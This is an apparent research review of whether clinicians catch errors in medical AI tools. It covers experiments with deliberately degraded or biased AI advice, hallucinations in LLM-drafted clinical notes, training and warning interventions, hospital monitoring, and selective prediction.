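In practice, clinicians learn of many errors late or never. A false alarm for cancer usually leads to more tests, which show that it was false, but a patient whose cancer is missed goes home and may be diagnosed a year later at another hospital. If a clinician learns of only half of the AI's errors, the chance of seeing two or more among the ten affected patients falls from 62% to 26%. If the clinician learns of a quarter, it falls to 9%.

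Some outcomes never show whether a diagnosis was right. If the AI and the doctor both diagnose pneumonia and the patient recovers after antibiotics, nobody may learn whether the patient had it. The record will still list pneumonia, so anyone who later checks the AI against the record will count its diagnosis as correct.

### A heart-sound tool that stopped working

A tool that gets worse for everyone should be easier to notice than one that fails a single group. Schlicker and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice such a decline. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in validation as 96%.

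The researchers had set the recommendations by hand so that the AI got worse with every block of ten recordings. In the last block it was always wrong, and as a further clue, the audio and the waveform image came from different recordings. Participants got no feedback on their answers, so the main sign that the AI was failing was that its recommendations kept conflicting with what they heard. The table gives estimates of how often this would happen to a listener who is right 80% of the time without the AI and whose errors are independent of the AI's.

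| Block | AI correct | False alarms | Missed abnormalities | Expected disagreements in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 8.0 |

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, so they must have overridden some of its correct answers. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than participants who had not yet seen its answer. In the last block the AI was wrong on every case, and participants rejected 58% of its answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

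Few participants noticed the decline. After the experiment, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said its reliability had dropped. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero.

Participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. Their confidence in their own answers fell about as far as their trust in the AI, and it fell sooner. Those who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's also became less confident in that first answer, although their first answers did not become significantly less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgement.

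That response was sensible for the first few disagreements, but not by the last block. If the AI had been right 96% of the time, a listener who is right 80% of the time would have disagreed with it on about two of every ten recordings. Eight or more disagreements would occur by chance in fewer than one in 5,000 such blocks. But listeners could reason this way only if they trusted that they were right 80% of the time, and participants rated their own skill with a stethoscope at only 3 out of 5 on average.

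### Judging first did not help

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes users think independently. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help because doctors who have already chosen an answer should be less anchored on the AI's and should notice more easily when the two differ.

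The trial gives no sign that judging before seeing the AI's answer improved accuracy, and only weak evidence that it reduced it. Over all four blocks, the groups were about equally accurate (P = 0.72). In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52.1% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 64.6% of the time. The change in accuracy across blocks differed significantly between the groups (P = 0.037), but the last-block gap of 12.5 percentage points is less certain, because its margin of error, estimated from the spread of the scores, is about 14 points.

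Judging first did not help participants notice the failure either. When asked, eight of the 24 who judged first said that the AI's reliability had dropped, compared with ten of the 24 in the other group. Those who judged first could see how often the AI contradicted them, but most did not conclude that it was failing. This was one version of cognitive forcing in one task, and other ways of timing or displaying advice may work better.

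The trial's design limits how far its results apply. No group worked with an AI that stayed reliable, so some of the 18 who reported a decline may have done so only because the question suggested one. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the fall in accuracy, though the stable unaided answers make that less likely. The mismatched sound and picture also make it impossible to tell which fault produced the results in the last block. Experience made no difference, but 11 experienced doctors are too few to rule out a benefit.

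Participants also had no patient in front of them and no other information, such as blood pressure. A doctor on a ward would have more information to check the AI against, but would also be busier. A real malfunction would probably be slower and more uneven than a drop to zero within 40 recordings. The errors in this study were not concentrated in one kind of patient. If they had been, and the model had kept working well for most patients, users would have had even less reason to suspect a problem.

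*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, an earlier experiment, also found that wrong advice hardly affected clinicians' impressions. Clinicians chose antidepressants with or without a recommendation from a machine-learning system. Incorrect recommendations lowered their accuracy score from 0.357 to 0.299. Their confidence was nearly the same either way (averaging 3.67 and 3.62), and they rated incorrect recommendations only slightly less useful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52). A hospital would therefore have learned little about when the system was wrong by asking these clinicians whether it was helping.

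### When outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians who immediately saw every patient's outcome would learn from this feedback that an AI was wrong. The two experiments included 223 physicians after exclusions, 105 in the first and 118 in the second, all recruited through the online survey platform Prolific.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In both experiments, the labels were unrelated to how patients responded to the drug. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with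 or without it.

At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct answer as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| Experiment and measure | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1: patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% |
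| 1: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| 2: patients given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| 2: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Physicians followed the labels in both experiments and still believed them at the end. In the first experiment, they withheld a drug from patients who would have benefited from it. If a real model attached such a label to one ethnic group, doctors using it would undertreat that group.

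The physicians' choices also shaped the evidence they saw. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 labelled less sensitive. The second group did worse only because fewer of them got the drug. A doctor who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, the doctor had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. The typical physician left only about three patients labelled highly sensitive untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

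The outcomes were also weaker evidence against the labels than the paper suggests. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With groups that small, the two recovery rates will differ by more than 28 percentage points by chance about one time in twenty, even when the drug works equally well for both. A physician who initially believed in a 20-point difference would often have seen nothing that ruled it out. The numbers were too small, as with the ten patients, but here physicians learned every outcome immediately.

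The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse in this way, because the drug had no effect and they could have seen that by pooling all 60 patients. Still, the wording of the question may have inflated the error. Some physicians may have reported how often patients recovered on the drug instead of how much the drug added, since the ratings for highly sensitive patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. That would not explain why they rated the same drug about 20 points lower for patients with the other label.

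Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. Doctors normally work within classification systems that others have validated, and these participants knew nothing else about the disease or the patients. Nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Neither experiment included labels from a human source, so the results don't show that physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among members of the public doing a similar task.

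In the first experiment, after treating all 60 patients, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, above the midpoint. Neither this rating nor their general attitude towards AI significantly predicted how often they gave the drug. Physicians who said they were wary of AI seem to have followed its labels about as often as those who were enthusiastic.

### Errors in written drafts

Clinicians who check an AI-written note have an advantage over the heart-sound listeners because they were present for the events it describes. But according to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of predictive and generative systems, a false statement in fluent text is harder to recognise than a wrong score.

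Many documents of this kind can contain errors even when few of their sentences do. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of those written by GPT-4, 42% contained hallucinations, 47% left out relevant clinical information, and only 33% had no errors. Most errors had little potential for harm. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these rates are a poor guide to current tools, but newer models may still make errors in the same parts of a summary. GPT-4's hallucinations were most common in the plan for the patient's care, and its omissions were most common in the history and physical examination.

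*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a larger evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences. The evaluation found a hallucination rate of 1.47%, and 44% of the hallucinations were serious enough to affect diagnosis or care. That is about one hallucination every 68 sentences and a serious one every 155. If errors fell independently, more than a third of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination. A doctor could therefore read several error-free notes in a row and start to skim, even though the next one might well contain an error.

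*For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is a much better result than in the heart-sound trial, but speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in context, which a reader can spot without remembering the consultation. A language model is more likely to produce a plausible but false sentence.

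A trial in a children's emergency department gives more direct evidence on language models. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial, which appeared as a preprint in October 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have discharge documents assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of which had AI drafts. Doctors reviewed and signed every draft.

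The doctors removed 18 of the 22 additions (82%) that the model made without support in the record, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations (27%) that it expanded incorrectly. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although errors in the same draft or reviewed by the same doctor are not fully independent.

A plausible explanation is that the two errors look different to someone who knows the case. An invented symptom or instruction is a new claim, and a doctor who examined the child an hour earlier can see that it doesn't belong. But the doctor expects to find abbreviations such as "MS", which can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). A doctor who already knows which one was meant may overlook the wrong expansion and leave it in the note for the next doctor, who doesn't have that knowledge.

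Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors of these two kinds remained. A hospital that took editing as evidence of careful review would have been falsely reassured. None of the discrepancies in the final medical records was rated as seriously consequential, but with only 58 AI drafts, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5%.

Editing can also remove correct material. JUCM, an urgent care journal, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without a language model. They wrote higher-scoring notes with the model than alone, but their edited versions scored slightly lower for completeness than the model's unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5).

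Simulation studies cited in *For the record* suggest that omissions are particularly hard to find. Correct text can also look wrong. Sun, of a general practice department in Shenzhen, co-wrote a case study of a doctor's use of language models with real patients. The model combined details from different parts of the record without showing where each came from, so some real details looked fabricated. A doctor who deletes such a detail makes the note worse while appearing to exercise careful oversight. Linking each statement to its source would make both kinds of mistake easier to check.

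### What hospitals and developers can see

AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, says clinicians are the "final filter" for AI output but often have limited insight into how the AI reached its conclusion. Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to support clinicians with monitoring tools that track changes in how common a condition is and in the mix of patients.

A high error rate is much easier to detect across many patients. If a hospital pools 500 patients from the affected group in the earlier example, it should expect about 100 errors at an error rate of 20%, compared with 20 at a rate of 4%. Even if only a quarter of the errors are discovered, the expected counts are 25 and 5, far enough apart that random variation would almost never make one rate look like the other. A developer combining data from many hospitals could find the same pattern in a much rarer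 group.

The hospital still has to look at the right measures. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* recommends checking the model's performance in each group of patients at the thresholds doctors use, with a margin of error for each result. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists more measures, including false positives and false negatives, subgroup performance, missing data, override rates and safety events. If performance drops, the hospital can recalibrate the model, restrict its use or withdraw it.

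Delayed outcomes are a problem for hospitals as well as clinicians. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, therefore recommends monitoring substitute signals until true outcomes arrive, such as changes in the model's scores, stated confidence and input data. The British breast screening team used recall rates in this way.

Signals of this kind detect changes in a model, so they miss errors that were present from the start. A model that has underdiagnosed heart failure in women since its first day will give much the same scores this year as last year and won't trigger a drift alarm. Finding that bias requires comparing the model's output with true diagnoses, separately for women and men. Even then, the recorded diagnoses may have the same bias, as recorded costs did for the cost-based score.

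*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* observes that many institutions deploy AI without a sustainable way to track its performance, so a model can stay in use while it gets worse unnoticed. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* calls this "silent failure" and notes that existing rules are inconsistent about what counts as drift and how to respond to it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of prediction models in routine care, found that only a handful of studies had examined performance by race, sex or socioeconomic status. Those studies found unequal rates of false alarms and scores that no longer matched patients' true risk.

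Responsibility for monitoring may also be unclear. In the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, people who work with these models commonly reported drift. One described a model that did well for a certain group but failed when they deliberately tested it on others. A clinician seeing one patient at a time has no practical way to run that kind of test.

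### What clinicians' reports add

Clinicians' overrides are useful data for this monitoring, even if each clinician misses many errors. Suppose again that reviewers correct half of the AI's wrong outputs and override 2% of its right ones. They will override about 4% of outputs in a group where the AI is wrong 4% of the time, and about 21% in a group where it is wrong 40% of the time. A doctor who reviews ten patients from each group would override about zero outputs in the first group and two in the second. Across 500 patients from each group, a hospital would see about 20 overrides in the first and 106 in the second. It could tell from this that something is wrong with the AI's outputs for the second group, even if no single doctor had noticed a pattern.

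The signal weakens if clinicians share the model's bias. If they caught only 20% of its errors in the second group, they would override about 9% of outputs there, or 46 in 500. An override rate can also be misleading. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes clinicians who routinely overrode or switched off alerts because there were too many of them, so an override there is weak evidence that the alert was wrong. *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* recommends recording acceptance and rejection by patient group because doctors may discount good advice more readily for some patients than for others. A high override rate in one group is therefore a reason to investigate, but a hospital has to check the model's outputs against true diagnoses to tell whether the model or its users are at fault.

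For written drafts, Yesil recommends comparing the model's unedited output with the signed document. This comparison shows what doctors changed, but it would not by itself reveal the 16 wrong abbreviations they left in place, because the two versions are identical at those points. To find such errors, someone has to check a sample of both versions against the patient's record.

Clinicians' reports in their own words can include details that these counts leave out. A database can only break down results by the characteristics it records, and it may not record that a patient had a pacemaker, no fixed address or an unusual scan. The British radiology specialist who said that AI missed rare tumours and the scientist who described blood results being misread for minority patients each named an error and the cases it affected. A monitoring team with the data could test either claim within days,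 but without these reports it might never have thought to do so.

A hospital can catch a failure even if most clinicians miss it. In the heart-sound trial, one participant in eight volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. If ten clinicians used such a tool and each independently had the same chance of speaking up, there would be a 74% chance that at least one would. This estimate is optimistic for bias against a single group of patients, which would be harder to notice than a failure affecting everyone. Speaking up also helps only if the clinician has somewhere to send the report and someone there compares it with other cases. Three times as many participants reported the decline when asked, so a hospital might learn more by asking regularly than by waiting for complaints, although some of the extra reports would probably be false alarms.

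## Whether training and warnings help clinicians catch errors

A hospital can warn its clinicians when it finds that a tool fails on certain patients. Even before it finds a failure, it can train them in how AI goes wrong. Both measures are based on the assumption that clinicians who understand a tool better will review its output better. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* links past failures, including the cost-based score, to gaps in AI literacy, but only as a hypothesis for others to test.

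A fair test of training or warnings would count both the wrong outputs that clinicians correct and the right ones they override, since general distrust raises both. Few experiments have done this. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that the factors researchers have studied most are explanations and clinicians' expertise. The best-known trial of AI-trained physicians did not test the effect of training either, although some readers have thought it did.

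### Trained physicians and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, alongside conventional references. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's public record, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

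The main outcome in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) was a reasoning score. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored each part.

| Outcome | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
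|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, and in three of them both groups saw the same sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the fall on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points in reasoning score and 37 points in correct first diagnoses. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% were unaffected by its errors, the fall in correct first diagnoses among those who did consult it was roughly 50 points.

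However, the trial, like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, had no group that worked without AI, so these figures overstate the harm from wrong advice.

### Why the trial does not show that training fails

Both groups had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled but doesn't measure the effect of the training. The published result would be the same whether the course helped or harmed. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points of reasoning score with the same flawed recommendations, the course halved the loss. If they would have lost 14 points, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only 8, it made physicians easier to mislead.

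Patel, who writes the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, draws a stronger conclusion: "This isn't an education problem. It's a neurobiology problem." But the trial measured neither education nor neurobiology. Patel also attributes the 14-point fall to "AI exposure" and calls the lower-scoring physicians the AI-assisted group, but both groups had access to the same model and differed only in whether someone had tampered with its advice.

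To measure the effect of training, the researchers would have needed two more groups, both of untrained physicians, one given sound advice and the other flawed advice. They could then have compared how much flawed advice lowered performance in trained and untrained physicians. With 22 physicians in each new group, the margin of error on that comparison would have been about 8 points either way, so a course that reduced the drop from 22 points to 14 might have gone undetected. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* also enrolled only AI-trained physicians (72 in total), because it tested a nudge rather than a course.

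The trial shows that 20 hours of instruction, including instruction in judging a model's output, isn't enough to make doctors reliable at checking that output. A hospital that runs such a course shouldn't treat the certificate as proof that its doctors will catch errors.

### Trained physicians with and without a language model

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier study by the same group, tested whether trained physicians benefit from having a language model. The 58 physicians completed up to six cases each, either with the model plus conventional resources or with conventional resources alone. Those with the model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case.

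All the physicians had training, and the researchers varied only their access to the model, so the 27.5 points are the effect of access among trained physicians. The design therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the result underscores a critical need for AI education.

In the 2024 American trial by Goh and colleagues, whose participants did not receive this kind of training, access to GPT-4 made little difference. Training might explain why the Pakistani physicians gained so much more, but the trials also differed in the model, the country and the doctors. The Americans also had far less room to improve, since they scored 74% without AI and the Pakistanis scored 42.6%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that language models help more when doctors also receive AI literacy training. Neither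 Pakistani trial can support that, since neither included untrained doctors.

If physicians in the flawed-advice group did as well as the others on the three untouched cases, they scored about 62% on the tampered ones. In the earlier trial, trained physicians who had no model scored 42.6%. The comparison is loose, because the participants were different, the cases may have been too, and a flawed recommendation could still have contained sensible tests that earned points. Even so, the 14-point fall doesn't show that physicians did 14 points worse with flawed advice than they would have done alone.

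The model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it. Some of them must have ignored good advice, failed to obtain it or lost points in writing it up, so the course didn't teach them to make full use of good advice either. The two trials seem consistent with doctors mostly going along with the model, which would help them a great deal when it is right and hurt them a great deal when it is wrong, with or without a course.

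### What the courses taught

The short published descriptions of the Pakistani training list the capabilities of language models, prompt engineering (wording a request to get a useful answer) and ways to evaluate the output. The later trial's registration set a minimum of 10 hours with hands-on practice, although participants reportedly did 20. The earlier trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), gives the same minimum and much the same topics.

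None of these descriptions mentions bias across patient groups. Instructors may have covered it under evaluation of output, but the trials would not have shown whether doctors learned it, because the planted errors were wrong statements about individual cases, which a doctor could catch by checking the advice against the patient's history. Doctors need different knowledge to catch systematic bias, because a pneumonia score that is too high for everyone over 80 can still be consistent with any one patient's record.

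Shorter courses have produced encouraging results that are even harder to interpret. Al-Qaaneh (2026), in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, reports on 326 physicians from 39 countries who took a test of clinical decisions, watched a 1.5-hour online course and then took a similar test. Average scores rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who passed rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. But participants could use GPT-4 only in the second test, so they might have improved just as much with the model alone. The study had no control group because, according to Al-Qaaneh, the course was the main incentive to take part.

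The course told physicians to examine the model's answers and reasoning before accepting them, but the study didn't report how they responded when an answer was wrong. It found that they came away more confident in AI's accuracy and more willing to use it with patients. That is good if the model is accurate, but it is a mixed result for oversight, because a doctor who has just seen a tool raise a test score by 20 points has less reason to doubt its next answer. The sample was also self-selected, and only about one in five of the 1,665 eligible physicians finished.

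In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate, and 94 stayed the same. More than a quarter of the students whose accuracy changed therefore got worse, shortly after a lecture on the technology's limitations. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than the unchanged students did. They apparently recognized that the AI had influenced them but couldn't tell whether it had made them more accurate.

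Everyone in this study heard the lecture too, so there is no way to tell whether it changed the number who got worse. Students at this stage also know much less medicine than the physicians who would review AI output in a hospital, and the weakest students gained the most from the chatbot.

*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* examined nurses at a single Romanian hospital that used AI to warn of deteriorating patients. Nurses who knew more about the legal rules on AI were much more likely to use the system as procedure required. Nurses with governance training also followed procedure more often, but that link weakened once the researchers adjusted for legal literacy, and it was no longer significant after weighting. The data come from one point in time, so the link between legal knowledge and following procedure may exist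 because conscientious nurses do both. A nurse can also follow every step of a procedure, including the documentation, and still accept a wrong alert.

### Randomly assigned warnings

A warning is much easier to test than a 20-hour course, because researchers can show it to half the participants a minute before they start. One experiment has tested a warning with practising clinicians. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists scored each breast in 15 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. They could click to see a suggestion that they believed came from a real AI, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong. In one part of the study, some radiologists first watched a video on the pitfalls and limitations of medical AI, while others watched one on its strengths, one on both, or none.

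The videos made no significant difference to diagnostic error. Across the whole experiment, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

This is weak evidence that warnings don't work. The 92 radiologists were split into seven groups, three of which tested explanations, so only about 13 radiologists saw each video. Each radiologist faced eight wrong suggestions, which gives about 104 decisions per group. At 28% accuracy, the margin of error when comparing two such groups is at least 12 percentage points, and it is larger if some radiologists are consistently better than others.

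The measure of error may have been a bigger problem. The researchers report average errors of 0.06 and 0.05 points on the BI-RADS scale for radiologists with more and less experience of AI. But 36% of all decisions were off by at least one point, so the average error must have been at least 0.36 points, ignoring whether scores were too high or too low. The reported figures only make sense if scores that were too high cancelled out scores that were too low. Half of the planted errors were too high and half were too low. If the researchers used the same measure to compare the videos, radiologists who accepted every wrong suggestion and radiologists who rejected them all could both have averaged close to zero.

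The clearest results on warnings come from people with no medical training. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, describe three experiments in which participants played the part of doctors diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether a tissue image contained more dark or more light cells. The supposed AI was right about every kind of image except one, a 60/40 mix with one particular shade in the majority, which it always got wrong. After 60 images with the AI, participants classified 25 more without it.

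In the first experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither. The other two experiments used a general message that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The table shows how often participants misclassified the images on which the AI was biased, both with its advice and after the advice was removed. The middle column covers images with the opposite 60/40 mix, which were about as hard to classify but on which the AI was right.

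| Experiment and information given | Errors when AI was wrong | Errors on similar images when AI was right | Errors on biased image type after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: none | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: none | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: none | 35% | 3% | 24% |
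| 3: warned, no AI at any point | 4% | 13% | 6% |

(In the last row, participants saw the same images without advice.)

The general warning worked in the second experiment but barely worked in the third, although the wording was the same and both samples came from the same online platform. The average reduction across the two was about 8 points, while the gap between unwarned participants and those who never saw the AI's advice was roughly 28 points. A one-sentence warning probably helps a little but leaves most of the harm from the AI's advice.

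Vicente and Matute stress that it is better to state the error rate than the accuracy rate. Their results favored stating the error rate, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning kept people from carrying the AI's bias into their later decisions. The evidence for this is indirect, because it rests on comparisons with people who had never had AI advice. Unwarned participants later did significantly worse than those people, and warned participants did not. The difference between warned and unwarned participants (15% against 24%) was not significant.

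When the AI was correct, warned participants did about as well as unwarned ones, so the warning doesn't seem to have lowered their trust in the AI overall. The task's ease doesn't fully explain this result in the third experiment, where people without AI misclassified 13% of the images the AI got right, and people with AI misclassified 3% to 5%. But participants had practised a simple rule for finding the right answer. A radiologist reading an ambiguous scan has no such rule, so a warning might lead them to reject more good advice.

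Participants in the first experiment also estimated afterwards how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was 17%. Those who had read nothing about its accuracy estimated 22%, which was closer than the estimates of the two informed groups (27% and 35%), but they followed wrong advice most often. Knowing how often a tool fails evidently doesn't ensure that someone will recognise a particular failure.

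### Telling clinicians where a model fails

None of these warnings identified the cases the AI got wrong. *One Size Fits None* (2025) proposes that medical AI come with a leaflet that gives this information, like the package insert in a box of medicine. The leaflet would report the model's performance in each subgroup, describe the patients in the training data and include a disclaimer for groups that were probably underrepresented. Clinicians could use it to decide when to override or ignore the model. The paper does not test the leaflet, and clinicians might not use it even if regulators required it.

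The closest study to a direct test suggests that training and warnings may not help clinicians catch errors. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Physicians first saw the results of a simulated clinical trial, which always favoured the same treatment. They then saw a model's predictions for the individual patient and, in some scenarios, details of how developers had trained and validated the model.

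Most physicians moved towards the model's choice when it conflicted with the trial, often before they had read anything about the model's quality. After reading the disclosures, they rated the model as more reliable but were largely unable to describe the validation they had just read about. The presence of a disclosure seems to have reassured them, even though its purpose was to warn them about the model's weaknesses.

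Siding with the model was sometimes reasonable, because in eight of the 12 scenarios the patient was too frail to have qualified for the trial, which made its results a poor guide. But in four of those eight, the patient also had chronic kidney disease, and the model's training data included no similar patients. Doctors who read the disclosures should hesitate to follow the model in those four cases. However, physicians saw the disclosures only after they had seen the prediction and chosen a treatment, which made the disclosures less likely to influence them. Hussain and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians said they wanted to know a model's limitations before seeing its output.

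A doctor who carefully reads a leaflet about an AI model's accuracy could still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose it reports an accuracy of 96% overall and 85% in patients over 80. A doctor who is right about 80% of these older patients should still side with the AI in most disagreements, despite the drop in its accuracy. If the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent, the AI will be right in 59% of those disagreements. To use the leaflet well, clinicians would need to know their own accuracy with the same patients, which few hospitals measure.

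Gaube and colleagues suggest that before using a tool, clinicians work through a set of cases chosen to show its strengths and weaknesses, instead of only reading about them. A radiologist who had seen a model misread images from five patients with pacemakers might remember that better than a reported error rate. Gaube and colleagues call the design of such training an open question, and it still seems to be one.

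Researchers could easily adapt the 2023 trial of biased models to test whether warnings help. One group of clinicians would read nothing about bias, another would read a general warning that AI can be biased, and a third would read that this model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80. If clinicians need specific knowledge to catch errors, the third group should reject more of the biased scores and still use the sound ones. The original trial had about 230 clinicians in each group and estimated the effect of heatmaps to within five points either way. With groups of that size, the new trial could show whether a warning recovers most of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased scores.

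## Changing how and when AI advice is shown

A specific warning helps only if someone has already found the failure and the clinician remembers it when seeing an affected patient. Some researchers have tried to protect decisions from AI errors without relying on that knowledge. They hide predictions that are likely to be wrong, mark doubtful ones, reword the advice, or withhold it until the clinician has made a first judgement. All of these can have drawbacks, such as missed disease, extra time or loss of the benefit of correct advice.

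### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

In selective prediction, the AI withholds outputs that are likely to be wrong and tells the user to decide alone. Developers usually evaluate this by simulation, which assumes that clinicians decide these cases as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states, using much the same set-up as the 2023 trial of biased models.

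The nine written cases were again of acute respiratory failure. Clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, and decided whether to give the standard treatment for each (antibiotics, diuretics or steroids). They assessed the first three cases without AI. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw the model's score for every condition. The remaining 134 saw the same scores, except that where the model was likely to mislead them, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the score. Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that the message gave no hint either way about the patient's condition.

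The table covers only the 28 of 135 predictions that the team marked for withholding. About one in ten of these was correct because the team wanted to imitate an imperfect rule.

| Measure | Clinician alone | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
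| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Showing clinicians the wrong predictions lowered their treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points. Withholding those predictions reduced the loss to seven points, which could be due to chance. It also removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, significantly more than the 31% they missed without AI. In respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may be worse than giving an unneeded one, since a delay in treating pneumonia can do more harm than a needless course of antibiotics.

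Selective prediction increases false negatives, as the paper's title says, but only compared with unaided work. Clinicians missed almost as many treatments when they saw the wrong predictions as when these were withheld. Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, also recovered almost completely. But when the AI gave no score, clinicians made fewer false diagnoses and missed more conditions than they did alone, though neither difference was significant. They seem to have leaned towards ruling a condition out.

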